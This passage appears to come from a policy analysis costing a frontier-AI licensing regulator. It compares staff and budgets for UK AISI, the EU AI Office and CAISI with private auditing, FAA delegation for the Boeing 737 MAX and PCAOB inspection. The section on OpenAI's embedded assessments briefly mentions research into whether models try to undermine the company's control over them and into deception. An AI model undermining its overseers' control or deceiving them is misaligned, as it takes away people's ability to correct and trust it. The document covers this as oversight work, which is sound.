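Britain announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, or $161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't say what period the money covers. It gives the cost of a jobs programme as £10 million "per year", so the £120 million is more likely a total for several years.

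The £120 million would come to £40 million ($54 million) a year over three years, or £30 million ($40 million) a year over four. Either sum would cover a large part of the middle scenario's budget before counting the money UK AISI already receives. Britain probably does not already spend far more than a licensing regulator needs, though it would appear to if the whole £120 million were mistaken for an annual figure.

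The Treasury's announcement does not include UK AISI's existing annual budget or headcount. Voss's figure of more than 150 staff dates from 2024. The institute was still recruiting in September 2026, so it may well be larger now.

UK AISI has at least as many staff as the middle scenario, but the new money is for model testing, research and technical standards. The middle scenario also has 85 people on supervision, guidance, incidents and legal work, or about 99 with support staff. Some of UK AISI's testers could become supervisors, since they already know the models, but probably few could draft a licence refusal that would survive an appeal.

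Adding all 99 people at ONR's average cost per employee would cost about £16 million a year. If the extra money has to last three years, this would use 40% of it. Britain could therefore afford the staff fairly easily, but it would first have to pass a law for them to enforce.

Under the British package, OpenAI and Anthropic are also to give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government puts in £100 million. A research laboratory can reasonably accept such help, but a regulator should not rely on it from companies it licenses.

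### The gaps as ratios

The next table shows each estimated size divided by each body's current size, so a ratio of 2 means the body would have to double. It compares staff for the European and British bodies and annual budgets for CAISI.

| Estimate | EU AI Office, two enforcement units (71 staff) | EU AI Office, all (140 staff) | UK AISI (150 staff in 2024) | CAISI in 2026 ($15 million) | CAISI, 2027 request ($27 million) |
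|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scenario: 44 staff, $15 million | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Middle scenario: 134 staff, $59 million | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| High scenario: 917 staff, $609 million | 12.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 40.6 | 22.6 |
| Institute for Progress, limited CAISI: 57 staff, $26 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Institute for Progress, equipped CAISI: 184 staff, $84 million | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
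| Pour Demain: 160 staff | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Voss: 200 staff | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | n/a | n/a |

The ratios depend more on the scenario than on the institute. All three bodies are already about as large as the low scenario requires, but none is close to the size required by the high one. A government that planned to license five companies and give each one fairly light review a year could reasonably say that it needed different staff rather than more staff. If reviews took as long as the NRC's reports on single safety topics, the middle caseload would need 267 staff (3.8 times as many as the two EU units have) and $110 million (7.3 times CAISI's 2026 budget).

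The column for the whole AI Office is the most misleading, because its middle-scenario ratio of 1.0 depends on counting about 70 people who work outside the enforcement units. Voss's target of 200 was for two units alone, and in mid-2026 the two enforcement units had just over a third of that many staff.

### What governments say in reply

Virkkunen described the AI Office's staff in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked after the news about Mythos whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that developers would soon have to answer requests for information and give access to their models.

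The point about access deserves some weight because access should save reviewers time. The point about staff deserves less, since "most" of 40 people could be as few as 21, and cybersecurity experts cannot judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. In the reply as Agence Europe reported it, Virkkunen did not estimate how many reviews the unit expects or how many hours each would take. Five members of Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, had written to the Commission in May that its staffing plans for the office did not match the scale of its tasks. They may well be right, but a shortage is hard to prove or disprove without a workload estimate.

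The Commission has advertised actual posts, which is better evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But these are contract positions, many will not be available until sometime in 2027, and new staff need months to learn how each developer works.

The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting in the summer. Panel members have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would add about 4,800 hours, or the work of roughly three full-time staff, to a unit of 40. That could be very valuable for a difficult question in biology or an unfamiliar kind of safety argument, but it would not cover much routine reviewing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, but cyberattacks are only one of the four dangers that a safety case would have to cover.

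Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, and the EU supports a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by twenty other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Cooperation could save much of the work of building tests, which would occupy about 70 people at an equipped CAISI, but each country would still need its own staff to make legal decisions and supervise developers. Even the savings on tests are uncertain while CAISI is not publishing its research and the US government opposes international regulation. A regulator should not plan to hire fewer people in anticipation of cooperation.

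In the US Congress, the main reply has been that nobody knows the right number. Obernolte said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on it, but this has not produced any money. NIST's request includes a starting point for a workload estimate, because it links a $27 million budget to eight published reports, or about $3.4 million each. The middle scenario spends about $2 million on each case. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since CAISI's money also pays for research and other work, but the difference is a reason to suspect that $59 million is too low.

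## Could a smaller regulator do the job?

Listed companies in the US pay private firms to audit their accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. People who want a small AI regulator would divide the work on safety cases similarly. Private auditors would check the evidence and run the tests, while the regulator would approve the auditors, inspect some of their work and make the final decision. Supporters argue that private organisations already employ many of the people who can do this, can pay them properly, and can change a test without waiting for a new rule.

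The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call one version of this a "regulatory market". The government decides how much safety it wants and licenses private verifiers. Every developer has to hire one, and the verifiers compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking. As introduced, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state's attorney general approve such verifiers. Hiring one would have been optional, but certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. Under both schemes, developers might pick the most lenient verifier. A regulator can withdraw that verifier's approval, but only if its staff can tell a lenient review from a good one, and most people who can do that could have done the review themselves.

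A regulator might save more effort by examining companies instead of every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that once a drug has shipped, its maker can't normally do anything that suddenly makes it riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because its safety depends on how a developer runs and guards its systems. They also expect competent officials to be scarce even if money is not, which is a reason for those officials to focus on the few largest developers.

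### What developers have agreed to so far

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that set voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

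The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the auditor a vague job, to "monitor model safety". The accord creates demand for auditors, but none of the dated commitments lets an auditor hold back a model or gives a public body the job of checking the auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which seems fair so far.

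OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups, announced in November, show in more detail what private review might involve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

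The terms differ greatly from a regulator's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each assessor, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing, equipment and office space. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

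OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

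Independence may be harder to secure than access. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, because the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Under a licensing law, the regulator would have to write such rules itself and check that auditors followed them.

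### What the public would save

The middle scenario can show roughly how much money is at stake. Suppose auditors carry out the full 1,500-hour review of each safety case and write a report. The regulator still spends 170 hours on the completeness check and the decision, plus 230 hours reading the auditor's report, asking questions and testing the weakest claims. That makes 400 hours per case, so 30 cases would need eight reviewers.

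Auditors also take over two of the four supervision posts for each developer, the two that cover its models and safeguards. The regulator keeps the people who deal with security, incidents and licence conditions, and all 45 people in its fixed teams.

The regulator then needs about ten new people to check the auditors. Five approve auditing firms, look for conflicts of interest and discipline firms that do bad work. The other five pick ten of the year's 30 audits and redo half the work on each, which takes 7,500 hours in total.

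| | Original regulator | Smaller regulator | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewers | 30 | 8 | 30 |
| Continuing supervision | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Law, guidance and incidents | 45 | 45 | n/a |
| Checking auditors | n/a | 10 | n/a |
| Support staff | 19 | 14 | 8 |
| **Total staff** | 134 | 97 | 58 |
| Staff cost | $46.9 million | $34.0 million | $20.3 million to $31.6 million |
| Computing | $7.5 million | $1.3 million | $7.5 million |
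| Outside contracts | $4.7 million | $3.4 million | $2.0 million to $3.2 million |
| **Annual cost** | **$59 million** | **$39 million** | **$30 million to $42 million** |

The lower figure for auditors assumes that each costs $350,000, the same as public staff. The upper figure assumes $576,000 for each of the 50 technical staff, which matches the bottom of Anthropic's pay range.

The public budget falls by about a third. Developers pay $30 million to $42 million, or $3 million to $4 million each, excluding any profit for the auditing firms. The whole system costs $68 million to $81 million, more than the original regulator, partly because two sets of people read every case.

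Auditors can hire people a government can't, which is a better reason to use them than shifting the cost to developers. A government could shift the cost and still keep the reviewers on its own staff by charging developers fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely does.

Covering fewer companies would also reduce staff and cost. With five developers and 15 cases a year, the smaller regulator would have about 78 staff and cost $31 million. More than half of those staff, 45 people, would be in the fixed teams. Cutting those teams to 20 people, as in the low scenario, would reduce the total to 49 staff and $19 million, but a private auditor can't do those teams' work.

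### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In the US, the FAA delegates on a large scale, letting some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian. They dealt with 1,500 people inside Boeing who acted for the FAA, about 32 for each official, though the FAA also had certification staff outside this office. The reworked AI scenario has 38 officials who review cases, supervise developers or check auditors, and 50 technical staff at the auditing firms. At the FAA's ratio, fewer than two officials would oversee those 50 staff.

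Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX found problems beyond the number of staff. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), from the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) adds that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". More experts would not have helped much if managers had overruled them too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations of AI may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions.

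Boeing also failed to classify MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, as critical to safety. As a result, the FAA gave it less attention, according to House findings reported by Good Morning America. An AI regulator would have the same problem whenever a developer described a change as minor. Auditors who accept the description will do a light review, and officials who read only the audit report may never learn that the description was open to question.

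The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General later reviewed the FAA's work at the request of the transportation secretary and members of Congress. It found that the delegation programme did not prevent Boeing employees from having conflicting duties, and that interference with them remained a concern (AIN, 2021). It also found that the FAA had not done enough to direct its oversight to the riskiest areas. The FAA agreed with all 14 recommendations.

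There are serious arguments for delegation on both cost and safety. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. His successor, Stephen Dickson, said that the certification system was not broken but could improve. The FAA said that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Flying was very safe during decades of delegation, and in 2020 Congress tightened the programme rather than ending it.

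The reply is weaker for frontier AI. Aviation had a long safety record and detailed technical requirements when it delegated this much work, and AI auditors would start with neither. The work also involves few enough people that a government could employ them all. However, AI auditors would work for a separate organisation, whereas the FAA's delegates worked for Boeing.

Reform after the crashes was slow. An expert panel held more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations in a report that the FAA has published. Some of the Boeing employees who act for the FAA doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these processes were not effective, although the audit covered aircraft production, not design.

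### The cost of checking auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Although it doesn't audit any company itself, it had a budget of about $400 million in 2025 and roughly 900 staff.

In a typical recent year, the PCAOB inspected around 200 auditing firms and reviewed parts of about 800 audits. Dividing its budget and staff by the number of audits gives roughly $500,000 and just over one employee per audit. The inspections themselves cost less than this, because the budget also pays for writing standards and punishing firms.

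At that rate, checking ten AI audits a year would take about 11 staff and $5 million, which is close to what the reworked scenario allows. Checking all 30 would take about 34 staff and $15 million, and would use up almost half of what the government saved by hiring auditors.

PCAOB inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But these auditors had long-established standards to follow and knew they might be inspected. AI auditors will probably make more mistakes at first, so a new regulator should check most of their work in its early years, then check less to save money if the results are good.

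### The case that $59 million is too low

Critics on the other side doubt that anyone, public or private, can staff the work at this scale. The reworked scenario needs 155 people, 21 more than the original. Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic have six people each, together less than a quarter of the 50 technical auditors the scenario assumes. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so the leading developers already share experts. The accord will increase demand for these experts without increasing their number.

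Higher fees should draw more people into auditing over time, and AI tools may reduce the hours each review takes. Neither is likely to help much by 31 December.

Apollo's assessment also suggests that the hours per case are too low. Six people working full time for four months would work about 4,100 hours, nearly four times the 1,100 that the middle estimate allows for the most worrying danger. If every new model needed that much work on one danger and 900 hours on the other three, each review would take 5,000 hours. If updates took half as long, the original middle scenario would need 76 reviewers instead of 30 and a budget of about $80 million. This may overstate the need, since Apollo is covering training, testing and internal use at one company and would not have to start again with each model.

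More of the work may also have to happen before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Ten developers would produce at least 40 reports a year, in addition to 30 safety cases.

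Faster AI development could also raise the number of cases. NPR reports that METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic has prompted calls for new regulation. If the middle caseload doubled to 60 a year, the original regulator would cost about $80 million. The smaller regulator's budget would rise only from $39 million to $46 million, because developers would pay for most of the extra reviewing. This is probably the best financial argument for auditors. Faster progress may not mean more releases, though, because a developer could put more improvement into each one.

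More money can't easily solve the problem of how quickly developers release models. OpenAI released about ten new models and major updates a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would release about three more during a four-month assessment.

Developers can also outspend the regulator in a dispute. In the middle scenario, the 20 people who do legal and enforcement work cost $7 million a year. Anthropic was spending about that much on computing and infrastructure every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026. A company may be able to get its way without going to court, as Boeing's influence over FAA managers shows.

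A strict licence gives the regulator some protection, because a company that prolongs a dispute delays its own product. But officials must be able to refuse a licence without their superiors giving way to the company, or even doubling the legal team would achieve little.

Some sceptics think the debate should focus on the shortage of agreed safety tests rather than of staff or money. In 2023, Toner and Fist reported on workshops with researchers, companies and campaigners, and concluded that it was too early to require particular tests because there was no agreed set. They wanted to start with a register of large models, which would let a small office learn about the technology and grow. They also supported developing private auditors and expertise within government.

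The models and much else have changed since then, but the objection still has force. METR's work at Anthropic showed that extra hours may not settle a question when the evidence is ambiguous.

However, developing the missing methods also takes staff. Ten researchers, with support and outside contracts, would add about $4.5 million a year to either version of the regulator. That looks like better value than ten more reviewers, at least until the regulator can tell developers and auditors what evidence would be enough.
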